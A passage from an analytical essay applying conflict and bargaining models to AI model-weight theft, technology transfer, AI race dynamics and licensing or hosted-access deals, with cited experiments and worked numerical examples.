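Evidence on this effect from real disputes is scarce because nobody can easily observe how much a government values the future. Some political scientists have tried indirect measures, such as economic growth, the time left before an election and the number of international organisations that two states share. These measures also reflect other things, so researchers turned to laboratory experiments.

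McBride and Skaperdas (2014) report an experiment with 72 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. In each match, two students contested a prize of 100 points, and each spent 30 points on arming. They then chose to "split" the prize or "flip" for it. If both chose to split, each got 50 points, or 20 after arming. If either chose to flip, 30 points of the prize were lost and a random draw decided who got the remaining 70.

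After the first round, the computer continued the match with a probability of 0, 0.5 or 0.75, which the students knew in advance. Two students who had split kept earning 20 points each per round. After a flip, the winner got all 100 points in every later round without paying for arms, and the loser got nothing.

A conflict loses 30 points once but saves the pair 60 points of arming in every later round. It yields a net gain on average if the chance of continuing is above one third, because the pair can then expect more than half a round to follow.

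| Chance of another round | Expected points each, split | Expected points each, conflict | Students choosing conflict | Matches in which both split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 | 27% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 55 | 63% | 13% |
| 0.75 | 80 | 155 | 66% | 8% |

The possibility of further rounds more than doubled how often students chose conflict. More than half of them (39 of 72) chose it more often at both positive probabilities of another round than at zero. But students also chose conflict a quarter of the time in one-round matches, where it could only lower the average payoff, so some either liked the gamble or misunderstood it.

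The difference between 63% and 66% is not statistically significant. The model predicts conflict at both probabilities, so the similarity doesn't contradict it. But in a February 2009 draft, McBride and Skaperdas had predicted more conflict at 0.75 than at 0.5, reasoning that cautious students would hold back at 0.5, and they described the evidence as mixed. The published version omits this prediction. Conflict increased clearly between the two levels, from 51% to 73%, only in the session where the probability rose step by step. The experiment therefore supports a difference in conflict between having a future and having none, but gives little reason to think that each further increase in the future's length matters.

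The experiment fixed arming at 30, so it tested only the choice between fighting and settling, not the claim that a valued future makes people arm more. Each student also made just one choice per match, so cooperation could not develop and no one could punish a breach.

Tingley (2011), in *The Dark Side of the Future*, tested a different reason for conflict, a known shift in power. One player proposed a division, and the other accepted or rejected it. Rejection led to a fight, in which both players lost a fifth of one period's prize and the winner took the whole prize for the rest of the game. The proposer's chance of winning was 30% in the first period and 70% from the second. A responder who expected the game to last therefore had reason to fight in the first period, when the odds favored the responder.

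With a 0.3 chance of another period, the model predicts a first offer of 73% of the prize, which the responder should accept. With a 0.7 chance, the responder should reject every first offer. In their second run through the experiment, responders rejected 51% of first offers when the chance was 0.3 and 63% when it was 0.7, a difference that is only weakly significant (p = 0.08 in a one-sided test). Over both runs, they rejected 53% and 58%, a difference that could easily be due to luck.

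The effect is clearer among generous offers. When proposers offered at least 70% of the prize in the second run-through, responders rejected 35% of the offers if the game had a low chance of continuing and 61% if it had a high chance. Many proposers offered less than the model predicts, which helps explain why rejections were so common even when the game was likely to end soon. The game had no arming for players to save on, so Tingley's result supports the broader idea that a longer future can make deals harder, but not Garfinkel and Skaperdas's mechanism.

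### The case for cooperation

The older argument about repeated dealings reaches the opposite conclusion. If two sides meet often enough, each can reward restraint with restraint and answer a breach by withdrawing cooperation. Game theorists have proved general results, known as *folk theorems*, showing that sufficiently patient players can sustain many cooperative outcomes without an outside authority.

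The one-period example with φ = 0.7 shows how this would work if each side gets 100 fresh units every period. If neither side arms, each gets 100 a period, but a side that builds a few arms can raise its payoff to about 170. If the partner then arms in every later period, both fall back to the armed settlement, where each gets 58.8. The side that cheated gains 70 once and loses about 41 in each later period. This leaves it worse off overall if δ is above about 0.63, so a longer future supports complete disarmament in this example.

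Now suppose the winner of a fight permanently takes over the loser's resources. A side that arms against an unarmed partner and attacks gets 140 in the first period and 200 in each later one. It prefers this to 100 a period no matter how much it values the future, because nobody remains to punish it. The two theories therefore differ mainly in whether the loser can recover.

McBride and Skaperdas make this reply in their 2009 working paper. They also accept that peaceful and warlike outcomes can both be stable at the same level of patience, so theory alone doesn't determine which will occur. They think the warlike outcome is more likely because its strategies are simpler, and because two sides that had sworn to punish each other would often be tempted to renegotiate. Skaperdas adds that folk theorems show only that cooperation is possible, and that enemies may lack the trust it requires.

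Experiments support the cooperative argument where defeat isn't final. Dal Bó (2005), from whom McBride and Skaperdas took their three continuation probabilities, found that a higher chance of continuing increased cooperation in the *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats. In *On the escalation and de-escalation of conflict*, Lacomba, Lagos and colleagues (2014) had groups choose between production and appropriation. Repeated interaction considerably reduced appropriation because some groups stopped fighting altogether, often after heavy initial conflict. To reach peace, players first had to leave themselves vulnerable and refrain from taking what a defeated opponent had. Two governments may be less willing than students to build trust this way.

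The First World War provides examples for both theories. Axelrod described how units in opposing trenches came to restrain their attacks over months of facing each other, while their governments kept fighting for long-term dominance. The two behaved differently probably because no raid on one trench could remove the enemy, but a government could hope to do so by winning the war.

A long future can also make a deal harder to reach, even as it makes the deal easier to enforce. Fearon argued in 1998 that cooperation involves both bargaining over terms and enforcing them. Patience helps enforcement because a cheat loses more from later retaliation, but it hinders bargaining because better terms are worth holding out for when they will last. Tingley quotes his prediction that costly standoffs are more likely where leaders "discount future payoffs relatively little". Talks over a twenty-year agreement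 on AI could therefore last longer than talks over a one-year agreement, even if the twenty-year agreement would be easier to enforce.

Enforcing an agreement against AI theft depends on detecting violations. In the disarmament example, if a side detects only one violation in four, the minimum discount factor that sustains cooperation rises from about 0.63 to about 0.87. If it detects only one in ten, the minimum is about 0.94. If most thefts of model weights go unnoticed, even two patient sides could be unable to trust each other.

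### Trade gains as a support for peace

Trade gives the two sides more to lose from war. In *Trade Interdependence, Arming and the Choice between War and Peace*, a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2025) again model two countries that can trade only if they settle, now over two periods. War may destroy part of the resource, but it gives the winner lasting control, so the winner does not need to arm later. If the countries settle, they must bargain again in the next period.

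Garfinkel and Syropoulos call peace stable if both countries prefer it to war and neither would gain by attacking alone. If war would be destructive enough, peace is stable even when the countries have almost nothing to gain from trade. If war would be less destructive, stability depends on how different their goods are. When each makes something the other can't easily replace, trade can secure peace even if war would destroy nothing, sometimes without either country arming.

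A simple addition to the two-period model shows roughly how much trade is needed to prevent a fight. Suppose trade raises the value of what the two sides consume by a fraction *t* in each period of settlement, and a fight ends the trade. The condition for conflict keeps its form, with φ/(1 + t) in place of φ. The less a fight destroys, the larger the trade gain has to be. At g = 3, a gain of about 1% restores the settlement when φ = 0.7, but about 37% is needed when φ = 0.95. At φ = 0.95, no growth factor could break the settlement if the gain were above roughly 54%.

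When the countries' goods are similar, Garfinkel and Syropoulos find that armed peace is stable only if resources are sufficiently unequal. Equal countries gain most from trade, but they also arm most heavily under a settlement, so each has more to save by eliminating the other. When resources are unequal, the smaller country can't arm heavily, so the larger one can devote fewer resources to arms under peace.

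Two companies that sell near-identical models have little to offer each other, so they resemble the dangerous case. A company with a strong model and a country with spare electricity or scarce materials resemble the safer one. But the historical evidence on whether trade reduces war is divided. Garfinkel and Syropoulos cite work by Oneal and Russett that found less war between economically interdependent countries, and work by Barbieri that found no significant relation.

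### Does a stolen AI lead grow or fade?

The growth factor is the hardest quantity to estimate for AI. A lead compounds if its holder can use today's model to build a better one sooner, and then repeat the process. It decays if competitors catch up through their own research, or if newer models make the current one obsolete. In Gan's model, diffusion closes part of the gap to the leader every month, so a lead decays unless the leader keeps adding to it.

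If a lead compounds, *g* may be large, and the two-period result becomes a serious worry. The rival has reason to spend heavily on intrusion now because success would bring benefits for years, and the owner has reason to spend heavily on security to prevent it. A deal that gave the rival a fixed share of today's benefits would do little to reduce either side's spending, since both would be arming over how large those benefits could become. If the lead grew so large that the other side could no longer compete, the winner would also save the cost of later arming, as assumed in the model.

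A decaying lead has a low growth factor, but that alone doesn't guarantee a settlement. If a stolen model loses half its value every six months, its growth factor g over a year is 0.25. At φ = 0.95, settlement fails at any g above 0.11, so the formula would still predict conflict.

The formula, however, assumes that the loser is out of the contest, which is implausible for a lead that fades so fast. Both the owner and the rival are still there after an attempted theft, whether or not it succeeds. If both arm next period as before, whatever happens in this one, fighting yields only φ times what settling does in both periods, so settling is better at any growth factor. The continued contest also allows retaliation, since the owner has a newer model each year that it can withhold from a thief it has caught.

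Copying also complicates the compounding case. A rival can use stolen weights to speed up its research, but the owner can do the same with the original. If both use the model equally well, the theft closes the gap between them and leaves both in the contest. The owner would then face a rival that is about as capable and has similar goods to sell. Garfinkel and Syropoulos find that armed peace is least stable in this situation.

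## When a technology leader gains from a transfer

When two sides divide output, each unit one side receives is a unit the other doesn't get. An owner that shares a model still has the model but loses part of its lead. A deal can therefore create value, even if neither side would have fought, when that loss matters less to the owner than the model is worth to the rival.

### The condition for a gain from trade

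Without a threat of theft, a sale can benefit both sides only if the rival's benefit exceeds the owner's loss. If a rival in another market would gain 60 from a model and the owner would lose 40 in future business, any price between 40 and 60 leaves both better off. If two companies sell the same product to the same customers, they compete on price once both have the model, so the rival will probably gain less than the owner loses. If the two care only about who is ahead, as two armed forces might, the rival's benefit equals the owner's loss and no price benefits both.

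Theft changes the sum because refusing to sell no longer guarantees that the owner keeps its lead. Let *q* be the chance that the rival succeeds in stealing the model if there is no deal, and suppose that a deal would end spending on intrusion and security. The total gain from a deal is then

(1 − q) × (rival's benefit − owner's loss) + both sides' saved spending

The next table assumes that theft succeeds one time in four and that each side would otherwise spend 5 units on it.

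| Rival's benefit | Owner's loss | Lowest price the owner would accept | Highest price the rival would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 25 | 50 |
| 40 | 40 | 25 | 35 |
| 30 | 40 | 25 | 27.5 |

In the middle row only relative advantage matters, and the whole gain of 10 comes from the spending that both sides save. In the last row the sale itself destroys value, but the savings outweigh the loss. If theft were nearly certain to succeed (q = 0.9), the owner in this example would rather give the model away than keep guarding it.

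The savings on theft and security are the least reliable part of the formula. In the settlement models, both sides keep arming after they agree, and a rival that has bought this year's AI model may still want to steal next year's. If the two sides care only about relative advantage and save nothing on theft and security, no transfer can benefit both.

### A leader and a laggard that may fight

A rival can also use the technology it receives to arm itself, which adds to the owner's loss. *Geopolitical Frictions and Technology Transfers* (Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2025) models this problem with two countries, a technology leader and a technology laggard. The technology is *dual-use*, meaning it makes a country better at producing both consumer goods ("butter") and arms ("guns").

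The leader first says whether it will offer its technology, while the laggard says whether it would accept. The transfer happens only if both agree, and in the basic version it costs nothing. Each country then divides its resources between guns and butter. With some probability there is peace and each consumes its own butter. Otherwise all the butter goes into a common pool, and each country's share of the pool equals its share of the guns.

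For countries that are indifferent to risk, a given chance of peace has the same effect as a secure fraction of output. The arming stage is therefore the same as the one described for partly secure output, with κ as the secure fraction. Arming rises with the two sides' combined resources, so both sides arm more when the laggard's technology improves.

The table shows the results of the model's equations when the two countries have equal labour forces, the leader's technology turns its labour into 100 units of resources, and no output is secure.

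| Laggard's resources | Leader's guns | Laggard's guns | Joint output of butter | Leader's payoff | Laggard's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23.2 | 10 | 76.8 | 53.7 | 23.2 |
| 20 | 29.0 | 20 | 71.0 | 42.0 | 29.0 |
| 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 60 | 40 | 40 | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| 100 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 50 | 50 |

A laggard with less than a third of the leader's resources puts everything into guns, because it has little butter of its own to lose and can take a lot from the leader. It also puts any small improvement in its technology into guns, the leader builds more guns in response, and joint output falls. Above one third, the laggard has enough resources to build as many guns as it wants. Half of each further unit it gains goes into the two sides' guns and half into butter, and the leader gets a quarter of a unit of that butter. As the laggard improves, the leader's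 payoff therefore falls at first and then rises.

When the laggard's technology level is 20 units, a full transfer raises the leader's payoff from 42 to 50, so the leader offers its technology for free. At 10 units, the transfer would lower the leader's payoff by 3.7, so the leader refuses, even though joint output would rise from 76.8 to 100. With full absorption and no security, the leader gains from a full transfer only if the laggard is above one eighth of the leader's level. Camacho and colleagues call the result a *low-technology trap* because the leader blocks access for the countries furthest behind. The laggard never refuses a transfer in this model, since better dual-use technology always raises its payoff.

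A partial transfer can be worse for the leader than no transfer or a full one. If the laggard moves only from 20 units to 30, the leader's payoff drops from 42 to about 35. The laggard would have to reach about 68 for the leader to be as well off as at the start. A leader that hands over an older generation of its technology as a compromise may be choosing its worst option.

### Absorption and security

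A recipient may lack the engineers, infrastructure or experience to adapt and use everything it receives. Economists call this ability *absorptive capacity*. The model represents it as the fraction of the leader's level that the laggard reaches after a transfer. The next table uses the model's payoffs to show how far behind a laggard has to be before the leader refuses a transfer.

| Secure share of output (κ) | Leader blocks if a laggard that can absorb everything is below | Leader blocks if a laggard that can reach only half the leader's level is below |
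|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% of the leader's level | 26.0% |
| 0.25 | 8.4% | 16.3% |
| 0.5 | 5.1% | 9.4% |
| 0.75 | 2.3% | 4.2% |

The leader is more likely to refuse a transfer when the laggard absorbs technology poorly, because the laggard then becomes strong enough to arm heavily but not productive enough to add much to the pool. If nothing is secure and the laggard can reach no more than a third of the leader's level, the leader never gains from a transfer.

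As in the earlier model of partly secure output, better security helps the leader but can hurt a laggard that is far behind. Camacho and colleagues state that the laggard gains once it can produce both guns and butter, but the derivative in the proof in their December 2025 version implies that it must also have at least a third of the leader's technology. For example, if the laggard has 20 units and the leader has 100, raising the secure share from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the laggard's payoff from 25 to 24, even though the laggard is already producing butter.

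Security and technology transfer may therefore have to be agreed together. If half of output becomes secure and nothing else changes, the payoff of the laggard with 10 units in the earlier example falls from 23.2 to about 18.5, while the leader's rises from 53.7 to about 68. But at that level of security the leader gains from a transfer, after which each country gets 75. A laggard that would reject a security agreement on its own therefore has good reason to accept one that includes the technology.

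As before, neither side pays for this security. It protects output rather than the technology itself, so locking the leader's laboratories would not raise κ.

### Paying for the leader's consent

In the blocked case, with 10 units against 100, the laggard would gain 26.8 from the transfer and the leader would lose 3.7, which easily meets the condition for a gain from trade. The transfer fails because the model has no price, and any payment between those two figures would apparently solve the problem.

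That works if the laggard pays after the contested output has been divided, but by then it already has the technology and has no reason to pay. If the laggard instead pays before arming, and no output is secure, the resources it hands over go into the same contested pool as everything else. In the model, the leader gains nothing from such a payment until the laggard has given up half of its labour. Beyond that point, the leader benefits because the laggard has too little labour left to produce all the guns it wants.

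To make up the leader's loss from the technology transfer, the laggard would have to hand over about 53.5% of its labour. The laggard would still end up with 49.9 after the transfer, instead of 50, because both sides would then spend slightly less on guns. But a leader that received the labour first could keep it and refuse to transfer the technology, which would give it about 109 instead of 53.7. The bargain would therefore need to be enforced, even though it would benefit both sides.

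If the laggard can reach only half the leader's level, a transfer would raise its payoff by 14.3 and lower the leader's by 16.2, so no payment made after the division could cover the leader's loss. Joint output would fall from 76.8 to 75, because the extra guns would more than offset the extra production. Both could still gain if the laggard paid in advance with labour, which produces twice as much when the leader uses it. If the laggard handed over 40% of its labour, the leader would end up with about 57 and the laggard with about 41.

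In this model, conflict is over butter, and the laggard gets the technology only with the leader's consent. Adding theft would weaken the leader's position, though this is an inference and not a result in the paper. If the laggard could steal the technology and use it fully, the leader would end up with 50 anyway, so secrecy is worth at most 3.7 units to the leader, and less if theft might succeed despite the leader's efforts. A leader that spent more than that on guarding its technology would do better to give it away.

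### Civilian technology, small countries and patents

The result depends on the technology improving both military and civilian production. If it improves only civilian production, the laggard shifts resources from arms to civilian goods, and the leader arms more. The leader is then always willing to share, but the laggard may refuse because it would become more exposed to appropriation as well as more productive. Transferring a purely military technology always hurts the leader and reduces joint output.

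An owner could therefore gain from sharing a version of its model that is good at medicine or logistics and poor at attacking computer networks, if such a version can be built and the recipient can't undo the limits. General-purpose AI models are closer to the dual-use case, because a model that writes software well can help a bank or an intelligence service.

The one-third threshold comes from assuming that every unit of resources put into butter yields the same amount. In the December 2025 version, Camacho and colleagues instead assume diminishing returns in butter production. The laggard then always produces some butter, and the leader still refuses to share when the gap is large. If returns diminish strongly enough, the leader may refuse whatever the size of the gap, because the laggard puts most of any improvement into guns. How often a leader gains from sharing therefore depends on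 how strongly returns diminish, which nobody has measured for AI.

Whether a leader offers its technology also depends on how much labour each country has. When no output is secure, the leader never offers the technology to a laggard with less than a third of its own labour, and always offers it to one with more than three times its own, provided that the laggard can fully use it. For AI, computing power is a plausible counterpart of labour. If so, a leader would refuse a rival with very few chips, even one only slightly behind in method, because the rival would put its resources into taking from the leader.

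To test their predictions, Camacho and colleagues used patents that inventors from one country obtained in another between 1995 and 2018. They treated sanctions between two countries as a sign of potential conflict and classed the half of countries with more patents as leaders. As predicted, among leader–laggard pairs under sanctions, a 10% larger gap in patents was associated with about 0.9% fewer cross-border patents, while 10% more patents in the laggard, a measure of its absorptive capacity, was associated with about 2.2% more cross-border patents. When they compared only the top and bottom quarters of countries, the effect of the gap was weaker and that of absorptive capacity was no longer statistically significant.

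This evidence only weakly supports the mechanism. Foreign patents are a doubtful measure of transfer because they publish an invention but also stop local firms from using it without permission. The data don't separate dual-use inventions from others. Sanctions can also reduce patenting directly, whatever either government thinks about arming. The researchers tried strategic rivalry as an alternative sign of conflict, but that left only 75 usable observations.

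### Does shared danger favor sharing?

So far the leader has worried only about the rival. If a race to build more powerful AI could end in disaster for both sides, the leader might accept a smaller lead in exchange for a slower race. Two models help test this idea, though neither includes theft or voluntary sharing of the technology.

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied two profit-maximising firms that each choose how fast to develop AI at every moment. A safety threshold, such as the state of research on controlling AI, advances at its own steady speed. When the more capable firm is ahead of the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits. Each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's.

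The paper compares two patterns of behaviour. In *racing*, both firms always develop at full speed. In *pacing*, a firm that is behind races to catch up, while the leader may stop at some distance above the threshold and wait for its rival or for safety to catch up. Once level, the firms move forward with the threshold, provided it wasn't too far behind. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own capability raises its profit, β the rate at which its rival's lowers it, and *v* the speed of safety progress as a fraction of full development speed. The outcome depends on *h*, a measure of the disaster risk from racing:

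- Racing is an equilibrium, and permanent pacing from level positions on the threshold is not, if h < (1 − v)(α − β).
- Both patterns are equilibria if h lies between (1 − v)(α − β) and (1 − v)α.
- Pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not if h > (1 − v)α.

With α = 2, β = 1 and v = 0.5, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh consider a case between them, h = 0.9, where the leader starts slightly ahead. If the rival will pace once it has caught up, the leader slows down. If the rival will race whatever happens, the leader races at once, because that earns it 0.3448 per unit of initial profit, while slowing down until the rival catches up earns 0.3396. The danger is the same in both cases, so the leader's choice depends on what it expects the rival to do after catching up.

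A leader in this model may therefore wait and let its rival close the gap, but it has no reason to hand over its technology. The disaster risk depends only on the more capable firm, so a transfer wouldn't change the risk while the leader waits, and it would end the extra profit from the lead sooner. Sharing safety methods is more promising, because faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain. But the model gives both firms the same safety threshold, so it can't show whether a firm would pay to advance its rival's safety.

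The assumption about risk also makes the rival's progress look less dangerous, because it implies that a second firm with a dangerous model adds no risk as long as it stays behind the first. If each firm with such a model could cause a disaster on its own, through carelessness or weak security, a transfer would increase the danger and give the leader another reason to refuse.

Fudenberg and Koh also consider models that a firm has built but not yet released. If a rival sees them only after a delay, a firm can build a lead in secret, and pacing becomes harder to sustain when the risk is in the middle range. Suppose the risk is constant whenever the leading model is above the threshold, with a discount rate of 3 and the other values as before. Under their formula, the firms can then tolerate a delay about three times as long at a hazard of 0.9 as at 0.7. An owner might therefore gain by revealing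 how capable its models are without sharing the models themselves. Spying could also reveal their capabilities, but an intruder who can measure a model can often copy it as well.

### Sharing the technology or sharing the winnings

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a simpler choice, in which two states can either race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost all economically relevant tasks, or pause. If a state races and wins, there is a 15% chance that it causes a catastrophe for both. A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 1 minus the *winner's advantage*, which is 1 if the winner takes everything and lower if some benefits spill over to the loser. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence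 until it is safe.

States pause if a catastrophe would be bad enough relative to the value of winning. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race, with little uncertainty about what it takes to win, a mutual pause is stable if the harm from a catastrophe is at least 1.6 times the value of a safe win. If the loser would still get 30% of that value, the threshold falls to about 0.8 times. A state would pause while its rival kept racing only if the harm were much greater, about 8.9 times the value of a safe win in the winner-takes-all race and 5.9 times if the loser gets 30%.

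This model includes sharing only as part of the winner's advantage, but its equations can show what sharing might do. Suppose a catastrophe causes a loss of 3 and the leader would win 88% of the time if both states acted alike. The leader then pauses, but the laggard races, because racing raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. The table compares this outcome with two kinds of sharing, neither of which is in the paper. In the last row, whichever state wins safely gives 30% of the winnings to the other.

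| Arrangement | What the states do | Leader's payoff | Laggard's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | Leader pauses, laggard races | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Leader shares its technology until they are level | Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Leader shares its technology until they are level | Both race | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Winner gives the loser 30% of the winnings | Both pause | 0.65 | 0.35 |

When the danger is shared, a leader can therefore be better off giving up its whole lead, because the laggard no longer needs to cut corners. But once the states are level, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable. The leader would gain only a little from the transfer if both paused and lose much more if both raced, so it would have to be about 91% sure of a pause for the transfer to be worth the risk.

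Sharing the winnings is better for the leader and still more than doubles the laggard's payoff. The leader keeps its technology and its good odds of winning, and the laggard has less reason to gamble because losing is less bad. With these numbers, a mutual pause is also the only stable outcome. This result depends on both states believing that a winner with superintelligence would share the winnings. If the laggard doubts this, the incentives to race and to steal return.

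In both race models, a laggard can only change how fast it works. If the laggard could also steal, a leader that paused or refused to share its technology could still lose its lead. Sharing the winnings might also help here, since a smaller prize should reduce what a rival would spend on theft.

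## Whether licences and hosted access can replace theft

An owner that doesn't want to give up its lead can offer a rival something smaller, such as a licence for one model, the use of a model on the owner's computers, or a share of the profits. A rival that accepts may or may not stop stealing. If the owner keeps more control, it can take back more from a rival that cheats, but the rival also has more left to steal.

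| Form of agreement | What the rival gains | What the owner can withdraw | What remains worth stealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed weights | Private use of one model, which it can adapt | Support and later models | Later models and training know-how |
| Hosted access | Use of a model within the owner's limits | All further use | The weights and training know-how |
| Access in stages | Use that widens while it keeps the terms | The present stage and all later ones | Whatever it hasn't yet reached |
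| Joint development | Shared results and know-how | Further participation | Each partner's private work |
| Share of benefits | Money or services | Further payments | The whole technology |

### Licensed weights and hosted access

A licence for model weights gives the rival almost everything that stealing the same file would. The rival can run the model privately and adapt it, and may get support that a thief wouldn't. It then has no reason to steal that model, though it may still want the next one.

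Licence terms are hard for the owner to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites the alleged use of Meta's open-weight models for military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited, and concludes that legal terms offer little practical security once weights are public. A private licence is safer than publication because the owner knows who has the weights and can refuse to give that licensee later versions. For the most capable models, *Beyond the Binary* suggests allowing downloads only to credentialed researchers who meet security standards, much as the UK Biobank controls access to its health data.

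Vetting of this kind guards against careless or dishonest users, but it does little if the owner fears the recipient itself. A licence also creates a second copy for others to steal, so the model is only as safe as the less careful holder keeps it.

Hosted access avoids this problem because it does not transfer the weights. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, describe "structured access", in which a developer lets others use a model through an interface that limits how far they can change its behaviour. The main drawback for the rival is that the owner can end its access. Dennis and colleagues warn that a country that plans around shared benefits and then loses them may be more vulnerable than it was before.

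The owner may also be able to see what the rival asks the model to do. A company that wants help with its accounts may not mind, but an intelligence service is unlikely to send its plans through a foreign rival's computers. Hosted access is therefore least valuable to the users a government would worry about most, and a private copy keeps most of its appeal for them.

Cloud providers can offer computing power on similar terms, since they can grant, adjust or withdraw computing time. Dennis and colleagues suggest that they could also classify customers' workloads to check that nobody is training a high-risk model. But running stolen weights also takes computing power, so renting it to a rival could make theft more rewarding. A government that allows its companies to sell both kinds of access has to consider them together.

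### Access in stages

In a staged agreement, the owner first offers an older or more limited model, then offers more as long as the rival keeps to the terms. The later stages give the rival something to lose, even if it has already stolen the current model.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* proposes three tiers of access, which would narrow as a model's capability and potential for harm increased. Anyone, even anonymous users, could learn with deliberately limited models. Registered users could do research with stronger models, and only vetted organisations could use frontier models, whose weights would not be publicly downloadable. A deal with a rival would also need a rule for moving the rival up or down the tiers.

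*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, under which a country could buy large numbers of the most advanced AI chips only if it complied with an international agency's safeguards. A country that lost access could regain it by complying later. Exclusion would hurt because chips are hard to stockpile, since they go out of date within years or even months.

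Future chips might also need a regularly renewed digital certificate to keep working at full speed. Suppliers could then slow chips they had already delivered by refusing to renew the certificate. Engineers still have to develop this feature. The paper argues that the agreement would at least offer China a way out of the present controls, if inspectors could verify China's assurances.

If the agreement stalls halfway, the owner may be worse off than if it had refused to share anything or shared everything, as Camacho and colleagues found for partial transfers. An owner planning several stages should therefore consider whether it could accept any of them as the last.

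### Building a model together

A joint project lets partners share costs that may become too large for any one of them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* projects that a single frontier training run could cost $10–100 billion within a decade if past trends continue. It proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and leading companies, modelled on the F-35 fighter development programme, which has three tiers of partner countries. The tiers differ in how much countries pay, how much technology they receive and how early they get the aircraft.

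The allies' bargaining power in this proposal comes from their place in the chip industry. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan supply essential parts of it, and they could threaten to join a project without the United States. The paper considers that a poor second best for them, but the possibility may still improve their terms. Because their alternative to an agreement is a rival project rather than theft, the agreement is closer to an ordinary joint venture than to a settlement with a thief.

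The same paper argues that a joint project between the United States and China is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because the risks of espionage and model theft are high. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) notes that even joint work on safety could strengthen a rival, which might apply the results elsewhere or benefit from the knowledge and resources its partner supplied.

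*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews proposals for international laboratories, including a Multinational AGI Consortium, as a way to attract countries to a safety treaty. If all frontier work took place in one shared laboratory, its members would have little to steal from one another. But if they also keep their own programmes, each has reason to withhold its best ideas and to find out what the others are withholding.

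Narrower cooperation avoids much of this. Dennis and colleagues point out that the United States shares data on objects in space with other governments, including China, to prevent satellite collisions. Both sides benefit, and the data probably reveal little about how to build better satellites. Warnings about dangerous flaws in AI models might work the same way, provided they don't also reveal how to build the models.

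### A share of the benefits without the technology

An owner can also pay a rival a share of the technology's earnings. Dennis and colleagues define *international AI benefit sharing* as efforts to support and accelerate access to AI's economic or broader societal benefits across countries. They distinguish three things that countries or companies could share: the resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and the financial proceeds. Of the three, only sharing the proceeds gives the rival neither the technology nor access to it.

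One proposal is the Windfall Clause of 2019, under which AI companies would promise to donate part of their profits above a very high threshold. The companies would commit before they knew whether they would ever earn that much, which lowers the expected cost of the promise. Governments could instead tax AI profits and increase foreign aid, or a group of countries could buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends.

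*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) combines redistribution with technology transfer and measures against the spread of dangerous capabilities. Like much work on benefit sharing, it focuses on countries that current AI development may leave out. Few of those countries could steal a frontier model, so their support for such a scheme is weak evidence that a capable rival would accept it instead of stealing.

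Dennis and colleagues suggest that if the United States gained a dominant position in AI, it might share some benefits with competing states to reassure them that their basic economic and security interests were safe. They expect such programmes to face greater political and security difficulties than sharing with poorer countries. They also warn that sharing the technology itself could bring a laggard closer to the leader and lead it to join a race it would otherwise have avoided. Sharing money carries less of this risk, although a government can spend it on chips.

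A rival would also have to believe that the payments would continue. In 2023, only five of 31 wealthy OECD countries exceeded the UN foreign aid target of 0.7% of national income. Dennis and colleagues expect potential recipients to be sceptical of larger promises about AI.

### An illustrative price for hosted access

Suppose, for illustration, that a stolen copy of a model would be worth 100 to the rival and would cause the owner a loss of 60 in business or security. An attempted theft has a 0.4 chance of success and costs the rival 10. Without an agreement, the rival can expect to gain 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30, and the owner can expect to lose 0.4 × 60 = 24.

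Hosted access would be worth 50 to the rival and would cost the owner 20. If access ends theft, the rival will pay up to 20 for it, because at that price it gets the same 30 as from stealing. The owner will accept any price above −4, since access costs it 20 and saves it an expected 24. Both therefore gain at any price between −4 and 20. A negative price means the owner pays the rival to use the hosted model instead of stealing the weights.

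If the rival could not steal, the range would be 20 to 50. The threat of theft lowers both ends of the range, even if the rival never carries it out. Better security raises them again. If the chance of a successful theft fell from 0.4 to 0.2, the owner would want at least 8 and the rival would pay up to 40. An owner can therefore recover part of its security spending by charging more for access.

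With these numbers, a licence for the weights would produce a total gain of 34, against 24 for hosted access. Before payment, the rival would gain 100 and the owner would lose 60, so any price from 36 to 70 would suit both. But a rival with a lawful copy might pass it on to others. If the owner expected this to raise its loss above 70, hosted access would be the better deal.

A cash payment alone would fail because the rival would want at least 30 to give up stealing, while the owner would pay at most 24, the loss it expects from theft. Cash could work only if the owner also saved at least 6 on security. Hosted access works because the rival gains more from using the model than the owner loses by allowing it.

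### When the buyer keeps stealing

These prices assume that the rival stops stealing once it has access. If it can do both, a successful theft adds only 50, because access already provides 50 of the 100 that a copy would. An attempt still yields 0.4 × 50 − 10 = 10, so access reduces the incentive to steal by two thirds but does not remove it.

The owner therefore needs a penalty for attempted theft. At a price of 10, access is worth 40 to the rival after payment. If the owner has a 0.3 chance of detecting an attempt and then ends access, the expected penalty is 0.3 × 40 = 12. This exceeds the 10 that the attempt yields, so the rival does not try to steal the weights.

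A high price weakens this deterrent because the rival has less to lose. The expected penalty falls below 10 once the price exceeds about 16.7. At a price of 18, for example, the rival would agree to the deal and then steal anyway. An owner that bargains for the highest price the rival will accept can lose more to theft than it gains from the higher price.

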